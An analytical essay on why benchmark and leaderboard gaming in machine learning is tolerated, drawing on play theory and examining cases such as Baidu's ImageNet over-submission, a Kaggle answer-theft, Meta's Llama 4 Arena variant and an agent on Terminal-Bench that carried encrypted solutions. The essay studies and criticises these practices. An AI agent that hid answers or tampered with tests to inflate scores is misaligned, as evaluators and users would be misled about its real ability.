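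Developers also disagree about what the benchmarks test. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Some developers listed it under reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. In 36 cases a developer tested its own model on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI alone used ten of its own. Reiter (2025) adds that companies often ignore the better-designed leaderboards in their announcements, and suspects that dubious ones make it easier to claim amazing results.

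Companies have plenty of freedom over whether to take part, and 27 of the 139 announcements included no benchmark. The other conditions of play are harder to find. A benchmark table is part of selling a product, so it is not separate from ordinary business. Each release has a date, but rivals do not compete during a common period. The company already knows the scores when it publishes them, so only its readers can be in suspense.

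A company's table of benchmark results probably has no arena. Athletes also choose their events, but in the 100 metres a federation sets the rules, every finalist runs the same race and officials time it. A company can run its own tests, decide afterwards which results to show and even create a benchmark of its own. A widely used benchmark such as AIME 2025 might qualify as an arena in Stenros's sense, as long as companies run it under the same conditions. The table as a whole is more like an athlete's CV, which lists good results from several arenas and omits poor ones.

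The study cannot show how many poor results the companies left out, because Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, not at the longer technical documents that often accompany a model, and could not see results that companies kept private. Their data establish that the tables differ, but not that companies chose benchmarks to hide where their models lost. Readers and rivals may tolerate selective tables because they recognise them as advertising, which would explain their leniency without the idea of a game.

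### Benchmarking as sport

Orr and Kang describe machine learning as a sport, which they define as a domain where people compete for recognition within a community, under standardised rules and objectives. They compare a contest's dataset to a professional basketball court. Every court has the same lines, so a win in Toronto in autumn is comparable to a win in New Orleans in spring. Similarly, a shared dataset makes results comparable across laboratories that never meet.

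This definition is easier to satisfy than Huizinga's because it allows professionals and does not require contestants to enter freely, step out of ordinary life or stop at a fixed time. Arena fits it fairly well, since many sports also keep continuous rankings and revise their rules. Release tables fit it badly because the company competing also chooses the benchmarks. Orr and Kang still treat these tables as part of the same competitive culture, citing Google's launch of Gemini, for which the company used more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best result on 30.

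The wider definition also explains less, because it would cover a school essay prize or a sales contest, where cheating may meet very different reactions. Orr and Kang use sport to explain how benchmark scores gained authority, not to explain leniency. Huizinga had doubts about modern sport, so he would not have accepted the label "sport" as proof of play.

In *Sport shows how to use performance benchmarks in a positive way*, Leif Weatherby argues that sport is perhaps the only area where people have a healthy relationship with benchmarks, because fans keep the number in its context. When Faith Kipyegon ran a mile in 4 minutes 7 seconds, fans could compare it with Sifan Hassan's earlier record of 4:12 and appreciate the effort behind it. For Weatherby, AI benchmarking goes wrong because it is too unlike sport. Scores for human or machine intelligence lose their context, and people start to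 treat them as intelligence itself.

The essay idealises sport, where records are also an obsession, but its standard is useful for separating the three settings. Sculley and colleagues count a median of 1,400 forum messages per featured Kaggle contest in a single year, and competitors often share their methods and failures. Readers can learn from those discussions how a winning score came about, while a row in a release table may give them little more than the number.

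Sport also needs suspense, which can conflict with accurate measurement. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced a knockout chess exhibition on Kaggle between eight AI models, hosted by chess experts. A single defeat eliminates a model, which is exciting for an audience but leaves much to luck. Google therefore based the official ranking on a separate system, with more than a hundred matches between every pair of models.

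### Condition by condition

The verdicts below are inferences from the rules and studies above, none of which applies Huizinga's conditions to leaderboards. If play explains why people tolerate gaming, the explanation is strongest for Kaggle and weakest for release tables. Whether any of these contests meets the condition of no material interest remains open, because a contest's form is not enough to determine it. Sculley and colleagues believe that Kaggle's competitors often care more about recognition than prizes, but they report no survey of motives, and a high rank can be worth money in any of the three settings.

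| Condition | Kaggle contest | Arena | Table in a model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Yes | Partly: developers can withdraw unreleased models but not public ones | Yes: a company may publish no scores |
| Apartness from ordinary life | Mostly: a separate task, though organisers may want to use the results | Weak: votes come from everyday use | No: the table helps to sell a product |
| Limits of time and place | Yes: a closing date and a closed test | A place but no end | No common period or place |
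| Fixed rules | Mostly, with some discretion for organisers | Partly: the blind vote remains, but scoring and entry rules change | No shared rules for the table, though single benchmarks have them |
| Tension | Yes, until the private ranking appears | Yes for the public, less for developers who have tested privately | Little: the company knows the scores beforehand |
| No material interest | Open | Open | Open |

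## Cheats, spoilsports and unsporting players: what the theory predicts

In a few lines of *Homo Ludens*, Huizinga remarks that society is "much more lenient" to the cheat than to the spoilsport. What this predicts about benchmark gaming depends on the details. Huizinga writes that once a player breaks the rules, "the whole play-world collapses", and the umpire's whistle returns everyone to ordinary life. Yet the cheat still pretends to play, while the spoilsport withdraws and so shows the others that their game existed only because they agreed to it.

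Huizinga explains the leniency toward cheats through the word "illusion", which he traces to the Latin for "in play". A card cheat needs the other players to keep believing in the game, because otherwise they would stop betting. The spoilsport destroys that belief, so the players must expel him to keep their community.

Huizinga supports this with two observations. When a boy drops out of a game, the others call him a coward, whether he is afraid or has been forbidden to play. Huizinga also says that in more serious matters, cheats and hypocrites have always had an easier time than heretics, prophets and conscientious objectors, though he adds that people in the second group sometimes start a new community with its own rules. He offers no detailed cases and does not look for exceptions, so the claim is plausible but still needs testing.

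### Two difficulties in Huizinga's account

Huizinga uses "spoilsport" for two kinds of people. He defines the spoilsport as a player who "trespasses against the rules or ignores them", but explains the hostility toward spoilsports by describing someone who withdraws from the game. A footballer who openly carries the ball into the goal in his hands makes the match impossible, while one who walks off because he finds football silly leaves the others free to continue. On an AI leaderboard, the first would be like a developer that openly trains on the test questions and still demands a ranking, and the second like one that stops submitting models.

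Someone who never joined a game is not a spoilsport. In Huizinga's story, the Shah of Persia declines to attend the races, a game that means nothing to him. By this reasoning, researchers should be less troubled by an outsider who dismisses a leaderboard than by a leading developer that abandons it.

The other difficulty is that Huizinga's claim is only comparative. It predicts which offender a community treats worse, not whether it tolerates either of them, and Huizinga himself thinks that any breach ends the game. Organisers who banned cheats for a year and shunned critics for life would be more lenient to cheats, but nobody would say that they tolerated cheating.

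Leniency toward cheats is compatible with absolutely binding rules if a secret breach does no harm to the game until someone discovers it. This does not account for tolerated gaming, which is by definition known, because an exposed cheat no longer convincingly pretends to follow the rules. Perhaps a cheat who accepts the penalty reaffirms the rules, as a cyclist does by serving a doping ban before returning to racing. Huizinga does not make this argument, but his claim applies to tolerated gaming only if something like it is true.

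In *Play and Contest as Civilizing Functions*, Huizinga writes that "to our way of thinking" cheating robs a contest of its play-character, but that older stories often admire it. In the fable of the hare and the hedgehog, the hero wins by fraud. Pelops wins his race by bribing Oenomaus's charioteer to put wax pins in the axles, and the Kauravas in the *Mahabharata* win by cheating at dice. Huizinga suggests that in these stories outwitting an opponent has itself become a contest, "a new play-theme".

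Engineers might similarly admire an ingenious way of beating a benchmark, rather than punish or merely excuse it. This would be fair play only if everyone involved understood that trickery was part of the contest. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark score would not have agreed to that.

### Who accepts the rules and who accepts the goal

Bernard Suits defined the boundary of a game more sharply than Huizinga did. *What Is a Game?* (Suits, 1967) argues that winning has no meaning apart from the rules. A golfer who lies about his score may receive the trophy, but he has not won at golf, just as a poker player who hits an opponent on the head and takes his money has not won at poker. Suits concludes that a cheat cannot win, because by breaking the rules he has stopped playing and exchanged the aim of winning for another, such as getting the money.

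Suits developed this view in *The Grasshopper* (1978). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) explains that he distinguished two goals. The "pre-lusory" goal, from the Latin for play, is a result anyone can describe without mentioning a game, such as a ball being in a hole. The "lusory" goal is winning, which is possible only within the game. Because players must accept the rules for the sake of the game, someone who intends to break them whenever nobody is looking is not really playing, even if no opportunity arises.

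Suits derived four types of participant from these elements, and Mitchell quotes them in full in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*. A player accepts both the rules and the goal. A trifler accepts the rules but not the goal, a cheat accepts the goal but not the rules, and a spoilsport accepts neither. The goal here must be the pre-lusory one, since Suits does not think a cheat can pursue victory. On a leaderboard, this goal would be a high number beside the model's name.

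Suits also separates the game from its institution, which Mitchell takes to mean everything around the rules and the goal, including the track, the players and the spectators. Cheats and triflers still respect the institution, but spoilsports do not. This distinction makes Huizinga's point about the cheat more precise. A chess player who secretly consults a computer during a tournament breaks the rules of chess, but he wants the tournament to continue and its results table to keep its prestige.

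In *‘A vision of paradise lost’*, Burke (2021) describes himself as a trifler. He and his friends have played about 400 rounds of golf over two decades without ever keeping score. They use clubs and aim for the hole, so they look like any other golfers, but they happily attempt shots that a player worried about his score would avoid.

An invented leaderboard shows how the types apply. Suppose it has 500 hidden science questions, allows each organisation three submissions a month and forbids training on the questions. Four teams enter:

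- Alder, a start-up, registers nine fake organisations so that it can submit thirty times a month, and presents the best score as the result of a normal entry.
- Birch, a group of students, submits a model that answers every question in rhyme, and doesn't mind coming last.
- Cedar, a large company, uses its three submissions every month for two years and keeps every change that raises its score.
- Dogwood, a laboratory in second place, withdraws and publishes an essay urging everyone to ignore the ranking because it measures nothing useful.

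| Entrant | Accepts the rules? | Wants a high score? | Hides what it does? | Suits's type | Huizinga's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | No | Yes | Yes | Cheat | Cheat |
| Birch | Yes | No | No | Trifler | No special name |
| Cedar | Yes, as written | Yes | Not necessarily | Player | Player |
| Dogwood | No longer | No | No | Spoilsport | Spoilsport |

Now suppose that Alder announces its thirty submissions and insists on keeping its place. It still wants the score and rejects the limit, so on Suits's two main questions it remains a cheat. For Huizinga it has become a spoilsport, because it no longer pretends to keep the rules. Huizinga's distinction is more useful for explaining how others react, because they can see whether a team is open about what it does but not whether it privately accepts the rules.

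Cedar is the hardest case. It has received 72 scores over two years, so adaptive overfitting probably contributed to its final result. Yet it has broken no written rule, and it has done nothing wrong by either Suits's classification or Huizinga's. The same is true of several common kinds of benchmark gaming, including best-of-N selection where the organisers permit it.

### The unwritten rules of a game

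In 1981 the philosopher Fred D'Agostino objected that nobody can understand a game from its written rules alone. He argued that each game also has an ethos, a set of "unofficial, implicit conventions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that determine how people apply the rules in practice. A push that counts as a foul in a professional football match may be acceptable in a park, even though the rulebook is the same.

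Hemmingsen (2020), in *Cheaters Never Prosper?*, sets out the three kinds of conduct that follow from D'Agostino's view: conduct that keeps the written rules and is permissible, conduct that breaks them but is acceptable as part of the game, and conduct that breaks them in a way that falls outside the game. A common example of the second kind is the strategic foul, as when a defender trips an attacker outside the penalty area because a free kick is less dangerous than a clear shot at goal. The referee awards the free kick and the match continues. Nobody thinks the players have stopped playing football, as Suits's argument seems to require, or that their play-world has collapsed, as Huizinga's seems to.

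Officials take part in the ethos too. Hemmingsen cites the "let 'em play" approach in ice hockey and American football, in which referees overlook infringements to keep the game moving. They do this more in playoffs than in the regular season, which he takes as a sign that they are partly trying to entertain a larger audience.

Suits's defenders can accept much of this. *Formalism Conventionalized* adds the philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions to Suits's definition, so that conventions help identify and adapt the rules. Even if this rescues the definition, an observer still has to learn the conventions before judging whether someone has behaved badly.

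D'Agostino's three kinds of conduct leave no obvious place for Cedar, because anything within the written rules counts as permissible. Cedar's conduct is better described as unsporting play, which follows the written rules but breaks the expectation of good faith. In ordinary speech, people do not always distinguish unsporting play from cheating. Philosophy Now's *Galahad vs Odysseus* gives the example of tennis players who, in a match without officials, call a ball out when they suspect it was in. They break an unwritten code rather than a rule, but everyone regards them as cheats. They also deceive their opponents, which Cedar need not do.

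Whether an ethos permits a practice depends on what people think the game is for. Hemmingsen discusses J.S. Russell's view that officials should interpret a sport's rules to protect the skills the sport tests. If a leaderboard exists to measure ability, its organisers could reasonably forgive a team that submitted a fourth time because its server had crashed. They would have more reason to object to Cedar's steady tuning, which breaks no rule but makes the score less accurate.

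Hemmingsen argues that when gamblers play games of pure chance, such as roulette, only for the prize, successfully deceiving the judge can be part of the game, provided the cheat respects the judge's authority to decide who has won. He does not extend this to contests of skill, so it does not excuse cheating on a benchmark. But it suggests that if developers came to see a leaderboard only as a way of winning customers, they might regard fooling its organisers as a legitimate move, much as Pelops is admired in the old stories for his wax pins.

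The idea of an ethos can also explain too much. A theorist can say that the ethos allowed whatever a community tolerates and forbade whatever it punishes. To avoid this circular reasoning, a researcher would need evidence of the ethos from before the case arose, such as what experienced competitors taught newcomers or how organisers answered questions about the rules.

### DeDeo's argument that scientists sometimes play a game

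DeDeo (2020), in *When Science is a Game*, applied Huizinga's theory to scientific misconduct. DeDeo argues that at certain points in a field's development scientists literally play a game, in which each round consists of writing, submitting and publishing a paper. Huizinga himself had denied that science is a game. DeDeo limits the claim to fields that meet Huizinga's conditions for play, including some distance from reality.

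In DeDeo's account of that distance, economists may replace prosperity, which has countless causes and effects, with a single figure such as GDP per person. They can then compete to explain the figure without returning to everything it stands for. Benchmark designers do something similar when they replace the ability to program with a score on a set of programming tasks, although DeDeo does not discuss this case.

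He is also strict about a game's boundaries. He argues that authors cannot play a game on a preprint server, where they post papers before formal review, because they can replace a paper any number of times and nothing ends the process. By this standard, Arena's open-ended ranking is not a game either, but a Kaggle contest with a deadline could be.

DeDeo draws four hypotheses from the theory. One is that researchers will cite one another freely within a game but hardly ever between games, because a move in one game doesn't count in another, just as a chess move doesn't count in Go. This hypothesis has little to do with benchmark gaming. The other three concern loopholes, changes to the arena and the punishment of bad conduct.

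#### Players close loopholes that make winning too easy

A game needs tension, and an easy way to win destroys it. DeDeo therefore expects players to agree, openly or tacitly, to rule out such loopholes. His example comes from game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result depends on one another's choices. Theorists look for equilibria, outcomes where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But the folk theorems showed that, under very weak assumptions, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium. A theorist could "explain" any behaviour by following a recipe, which DeDeo compares to using a cheat code in a computer game.

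Theorists responded by restricting which equilibria counted. One restriction, applied to competing petrol stations, assumes that owners respond to a rival's price but ignore earlier price changes. DeDeo remarks that nobody had suspected business owners of forgetting prices from one hour to the next. He concludes that the restriction did little for our understanding of competition, but gave theorists another chance to show their skill on a difficult problem.

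This example does not clearly favour his explanation. Scientists who cared only about the truth would also want to restrict a theory that fits every outcome, because such a theory predicts nothing. They may also accept an unrealistic assumption because it makes a problem solvable. Leaderboards are ambiguous in the same way, since organisers may close a loophole to protect the contest or the measurement.

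An exploit that every entrant uses equally would help distinguish the two motives. If each team gains ten points from the same trick, the ranking and the suspense are unchanged, but all the scores are too high. People who cared only about the game could tolerate the exploit, while people who wanted to measure ability would have to remove it.

#### Arenas resist changes to their boundaries

DeDeo next considers *p*-hacking, in which researchers test many hypotheses and publish the one that happens to reach statistical significance as if it were the only one they tested. Best-of-N selection on a leaderboard exploits luck in much the same way. DeDeo asks why scientists, who understand the problem, resist the simple remedy of registering the hypothesis before collecting the data.

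DeDeo argues that the journal article is the arena, and that play lasts from submission to acceptance or rejection. During that time an author can reply to a referee by running another experiment or redoing the analysis. Registration makes the result depend on a move the author made before the game began and can no longer take back. Similarly, if a journal requires authors to share their data, the article no longer stands alone. He therefore expects resistance that concern for truth and ordinary social pressures cannot fully explain. He advises reformers to bring new requirements inside the game, for instance by having a journal start its review at registration or print a badge on articles with open data.

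DeDeo does not measure how much scientists resist registration or rule out other motives for resisting it. Registration takes time and prevents scientists from presenting a lucky finding as a prediction, so they could dislike it without seeing publication as a game. His advice suggests a test. Suppose a leaderboard's operators want to disclose how many variants each developer has tried. They could require developers to register each variant in advance on a separate public site, or they could count the variants themselves and print the number beside the score. Both reforms disclose the number, but only the separate register extends the arena. If developers objected equally to both, their concern would probably be disclosure.

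#### Good faith discourages accusations

DeDeo explains why bad conduct often goes unpunished by first distinguishing fair play from obeying the rules. In the bodyline scandal of the 1930s, cricketers bowled at the batsman's body instead of the stumps. A batsman who defended himself was likely to hit a catch to a nearby fielder. The rules did not forbid this at the time, but many people considered it unfair because physical intimidation was deciding the game. DeDeo makes a similar complaint about a footballer who repeatedly goes offside to gain an advantage, even if he accepts every penalty. DeDeo considers *p*-hacking the closest parallel in science, and compares faking data to doping, which he classes as cheating.

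His argument then runs as follows:

1. A game depends on players trusting one another to act in good faith, since the written rules cannot cover everything.
2. An accusation reminds everyone that the game rests on this trust, and makes them doubt whether fair play is possible.
3. A player who is not involved in a particular round cannot win it by accusing someone, but may damage the game in which he hopes to win later.
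4. Players therefore avoid accusing one another in public, although they may privately think badly of an offender.
5. If an offender openly acknowledges what he has done, silence no longer protects the game, and the community punishes him to defend the idea of fair play.

DeDeo contrasts this with ordinary social life, where bystanders often punish wrongdoers who have not harmed them. In a game, he expects accusations to come from people who have less to lose if the game is damaged, such as retired senior scientists, very junior ones and specialists in other fields.

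The second premise is weak when everyone can already see the conduct. Bodyline became a scandal because people did complain, and their complaints revealed nothing new because it had happened in front of a crowd. The argument works better for conduct that is hidden or open to interpretation, where an accusation can make people suspect players who have done nothing wrong.

The third premise fits journals better than leaderboards. One scientist's published paper seldom displaces another's, so a bystander gains little by attacking it. If a leaderboard's organisers remove the top team, every team below it moves up, and the runner-up may collect a prize. Rivals therefore have a direct reason to accuse one another that DeDeo's scientists lack. If rivals still kept silent, their silence would be stronger evidence for a norm of good faith than silence among scientists, provided that they had proof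 and did not fear retaliation.

In a footnote, DeDeo separates faking data from unsporting play, but his example of how unsporting players are treated is a scientist whose colleagues suspect him of forging data. They write him weak references and do not offer him jobs, but never put him on trial. This could reflect a lack of proof more than good manners. Judging bodyline bowling, by contrast, required no proof, only a decision about whether it was fair.

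#### The Wansink case

DeDeo's main evidence for the fifth step is the case of Brian Wansink, who ran a laboratory at Cornell University. In November 2016 Wansink published a blog post, *The Grad Student Who Never Said "No"*, describing how his laboratory obtained publishable findings. Its practices included reporting only some results, dropping inconvenient data afterwards and presenting unexpected correlations as if the researchers had predicted them. Other scientists began to examine his work, and by the end of 2018 journals had retracted fifteen of his papers.

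These practices were common. DeDeo cites a survey in which 63% of psychologists admitted to not reporting everything they had measured, and 27% to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted. He concludes that Wansink's real offence was to celebrate such methods. After the post, every psychologist knew about them and knew that the others knew, so staying silent would have looked like approval. DeDeo compares Wansink to a sprinting coach who boasts of training athletes to guess when the starting gun will fire. Officials treat any movement within 100 milliseconds of the gun as a false start, but a runner who guesses and moves just after that limit can gain an advantage unnoticed.

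But by boasting about his methods, Wansink also told critics which practices to look for and whose papers to check, so the retractions may show only that scientists act when they have evidence. DeDeo replies that many famous psychology findings are known not to replicate in other laboratories, yet have not been retracted. But an honest study can fail to replicate by bad luck, so a failed replication gives a journal much less reason to retract than a description of dubious methods does. A better comparison would be a researcher whom someone else exposed for the same practices with equally strong evidence. If journals treated that researcher as harshly as they treated Wansink, the boasting made no difference.

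Huizinga's distinction between the cheat and the spoilsport fits DeDeo's interpretation well, though DeDeo does not use it. As long as Wansink kept quiet, his papers appeared to follow the normal standards of the field. By describing his methods with pride, he implied that successful scientists need not take those standards seriously, which made him more like a spoilsport. Huizinga thought it very important in all games that players can boast of their success to others, and gave the angler as a familiar example, but Wansink was boasting of methods that did not meet the standards.

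### Predictions that could fail

Five predictions for AI leaderboards follow from these arguments, although neither Huizinga nor DeDeo made them. If play explains why benchmark gaming is tolerated, each prediction should hold more strongly for Kaggle contests than for the tables in model releases. Fair comparisons also need practices that the community knows about and can prove.

1. Researchers and organisers treat hidden gaming, once exposed, more mildly than open rejection of the leaderboard. The relevant comparison is with insiders who leave or openly defy the rules, since an outsider who never took part is not a spoilsport. The prediction fails if exposed cheats lose prizes and jobs while critics keep their positions and the respect of their colleagues.

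2. When someone finds a trivial way to win, organisers change the rules more often than they penalise the entrant. It would count against this if they usually disqualified the entrant or left the loophole open. If they were equally quick to repair exploits that did not affect the ranking or the suspense, concern for measurement would be a better explanation than play.

3. Accusers come mostly from outside the competition or from its margins, such as academics without a competing model, newcomers and people who have retired from it. The prediction fails if most public accusations come from established rivals near the top of the table, who would gain a place if they succeeded.

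4. Entrants who boast of gaming receive the harshest penalties. To test this, one would compare a boaster with someone who used the same method, gained about as much and left equally clear evidence, but whom others exposed. Equal penalties would count against the prediction, and so would a community that admired the boaster's ingenuity. An apologetic confession should also bring a lighter penalty than a proud one, because the apology reaffirms the rules.

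5. Developers resist reforms that extend the arena, such as a duty to register models before testing or to publish the scores of models they have withdrawn. They should object less to an equally demanding reform that stays within the existing contest, such as a new scoring formula. If their objections depend only on how much a reform would cost them or reveal about them, the boundary of the arena explains nothing.

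## Which gaming was punished, which was patched and which was let pass

Six cases from 2015 to 2026 show how organisers, employers and colleagues responded when gaming came to light. Organisers excluded entrants who had secretly broken a clear rule. Where a rule was unclear or allowed the practice, they rewrote it or let the practice continue. The reasons they gave are also evidence, because people protecting a game will talk about the contest and its community, while people who want a measurement will talk about what the score shows.

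### Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs had to recognise what pictures showed, and they kept the answers for the test pictures on their own server. A team could upload its predictions for scoring only twice a week.

In June 2015 the ImageNet organizers told contestants that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months (ImageNet, 2015). The limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48. The team submitted more than 40 times over five days in March.

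The organisers dated their discovery to 14 May. Someone may have tipped them off, because ImageNet wrote in its first notice, which did not name Baidu, that the matter had been "brought to our attention". They described the damage as a problem of measurement. With so many attempts, a team can pick the best-scoring of several near-identical programs (best-of-N selection) and let the test pictures guide its research (adaptive overfitting). The organisers told the researchers that their results were not directly comparable with other teams', and asked them to stay off the server and out of the contest for 12 months.

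Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Baidu first spoke of an "honest mistake" and later of "zero tolerance" for rule-breaking. The company's own review found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. According to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*, Baidu dismissed Ren Wu, lead author of the paper containing the results, who had already apologised to the contestants. His dismissal was harsher than the organisers' penalty, which would have ended after a year.

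### Stolen answers in a pet adoption contest

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption website, ran a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly pets would be adopted, based on their listings. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the winning team, BestPetting, scored 0.912 out of 1 and took the $10,000 first prize. The team had obtained the test answers, probably by copying them from Kaggle or PetFinder.my, and hidden them in its program behind dull function names such as "get_dict". The program used the true answers for only some of the pets, so that the score would look believable. Without those answers, it would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th.

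Kaggle treated this as fraud, and nobody argued that the rules allowed it. Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had finished sixth, exposed it. Nine months after the contest closed, he was volunteering to help PetFinder.my build the winning program into its website, and the cheat came to light because the program was being put to its original purpose. Few others could have found it, since Kaggle required teams to license their code as open source but not to publish it. Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to close that gap.

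In January 2020 Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, the member the evidence pointed to as the main culprit. Pleskov also lost the title of Grandmaster, Kaggle's highest rank, and his job at the software company H2O.ai, although he had entered the contest before it hired him. Bhutani (2019) had celebrated the company's Grandmasters in a post on its blog, *Takeaways from the World's largest Kaggle Grandmaster Panel*, which now opens with a notice that one panellist has lost both the title and the affiliation.

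Pleskov apologised, offered to return the money and wrote that his motive had been "Kaggle points", not the prize. This fits Huizinga's view that players compete mainly to be first and to be honoured for it. But the points also had market value, since H2O.ai advertised that it employed Grandmasters.

PetFinder.my and Kaggle condemned the team for different reasons. Andy Koh, PetFinder.my's founder, accused it of defrauding a contest meant to save animals' lives. Walter Reade of Kaggle wrote that cheating "erodes the awesomeness of the Kaggle community". Koh was concerned with harm outside the contest, while Reade was concerned with harm to the people who play. Either reason would have justified exclusion, so we can't tell from the penalty which mattered more.

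### Encrypted solutions on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, on command-line jobs. In March 2026 its leaderboard was led by OB-1, an agent made by the company OpenBlock. In *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, Monk Z (2026) described unpacking OB-1's software and finding that OpenBlock had disguised parts of the code. OpenBlock had since deleted the key pieces, but an archived copy survived. Monk Z's team did the inspection with its own rival agent, Ante, which had led the same leaderboard twice.

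Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* confirmed that OB-1 had cheated by carrying encrypted solutions inside its program. The organisers removed it from the leaderboard and announced a new submission process, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. They said their automatic checks can detect a wrongly configured entry, but they rely on the community to find cheating afterwards. They also listed another agent, Pilot, as an offender; its makers had uploaded the folders containing the tests.

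OpenBlock had already changed the time limits in an earlier version of the benchmark, which the organisers also counted as cheating. It replied that it had not known this was forbidden, and soon resubmitted. A misunderstanding could plausibly explain the changed time limits, but is unlikely to explain the encrypted answers.

Monk Z wrote the exposé as a mock guide for "fellow builders" and claimed to be entertained and impressed. The admiration was sarcastic, unlike the admiration for a successful trick in Huizinga's old stories, and Monk Z complained in the subtitle that "We Can't Have Nice Things".

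### Meta's special version of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. It was rated 1,417 on Arena, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*, researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the version on Arena was a different one that Meta had optimised for conversation.

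Meta had partly disclosed this. Its launch announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version", and the Arena entry had "Experimental" in its name. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, but that Meta had not warned readers that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. The written rules may have been stricter, because LMSYS's policy of May 2024 limited the public leaderboard to models that third parties could use. If nobody outside Meta had access to the experimental version, Arena should not have ranked it.

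In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena mainly blamed Meta's interpretation of its policy. Arena wrote that this interpretation "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It announced new rules but no penalty. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the special version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in these contests. Arena then tested the downloadable model. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that put that model in 32nd place.

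Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later gave the *Financial Times* a harsher account, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises. He admitted that the "results were fudged a little bit" and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun was an insider, but by his own account he had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company built on a rival approach. Zuckerberg may also have been reacting to a disappointing product. If LeCun is right about the motive, Meta's staff faced much harsher consequences inside the company than Meta faced on Arena.

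### What "The Leaderboard Illusion" found

Three weeks after the Llama 4 affair, Singh and colleagues published their study of private testing on Arena. They collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. If a model consistently named one company, they attributed it to that company. They concede that some of these attributions are wrong.

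"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, the start-up Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none. Meta released a single model from these tests, and the public never saw the other ratings. LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all contests, while Reka's busiest model reached 3.3%. Over time, Google received an estimated 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI received 20.4%. Together, 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7%.

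These shares matter because visitors' questions can serve as training material. Arena has no fixed test set, but 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January. To estimate the benefit of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% of it. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena, the copies beat a fixed opponent 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, as judged by another AI model. The Arena data did not improve their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

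Their remaining complaint was about retired models. Arena publicly listed 47, but the researchers found 205 that Arena had almost stopped showing without announcing it. Visitors' questions change over the years, so a model that leaves early keeps a rating based on an older mix of questions. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

The accusers had an interest in the rankings. Most of them worked at Cohere, and they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing a Cohere model less often than its commercial rivals. When they asked the organisers about it in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several variants in private. Other authors came from universities and from the Allen Institute for AI, whose models Arena also ranks. They disclosed these interests in the paper and called the conduct of the leading laboratories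 "a new low for the AI research field". The abstract of the later conference version is milder. It no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI, and attributes the 27 variants to "one provider".

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It said it showed the best models more often because users preferred that. It also objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the training experiment could not establish a gain on Arena. The objection is fair about the size of the gain, though the researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's.

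The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy had been secret. LMArena pointed out that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules let a developer test a model anonymously and withdraw it, but LMSYS described testing one model at a time and did not mention multiple variants. A careful reader could have known that private testing existed without expecting one company to run 27 tests.

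In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that Arena's first replies did not address his main concern, that developers could choose to publish only their best score. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores.

### How much of a best score is luck

Suppose a developer enters $N$ identical models. Each has the same true rating $R$, but each measured rating contains a random error with standard error $\sigma$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest measured rating is on average

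$$E[\text{highest rating}] = R + c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is the average highest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten ratings is therefore about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20. Most of the benefit comes from the first few entries, since going from 27 to 50 adds only two or three points.

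On Arena's scale, a model with $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, and 6 after 3,000. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models would be rated about 25 points too high after 1,000 votes and 14 after 3,000. The second figure is close to LMArena's own estimate of 11. Much of the disagreement about luck is about how many votes a model has when its developer chooses it.

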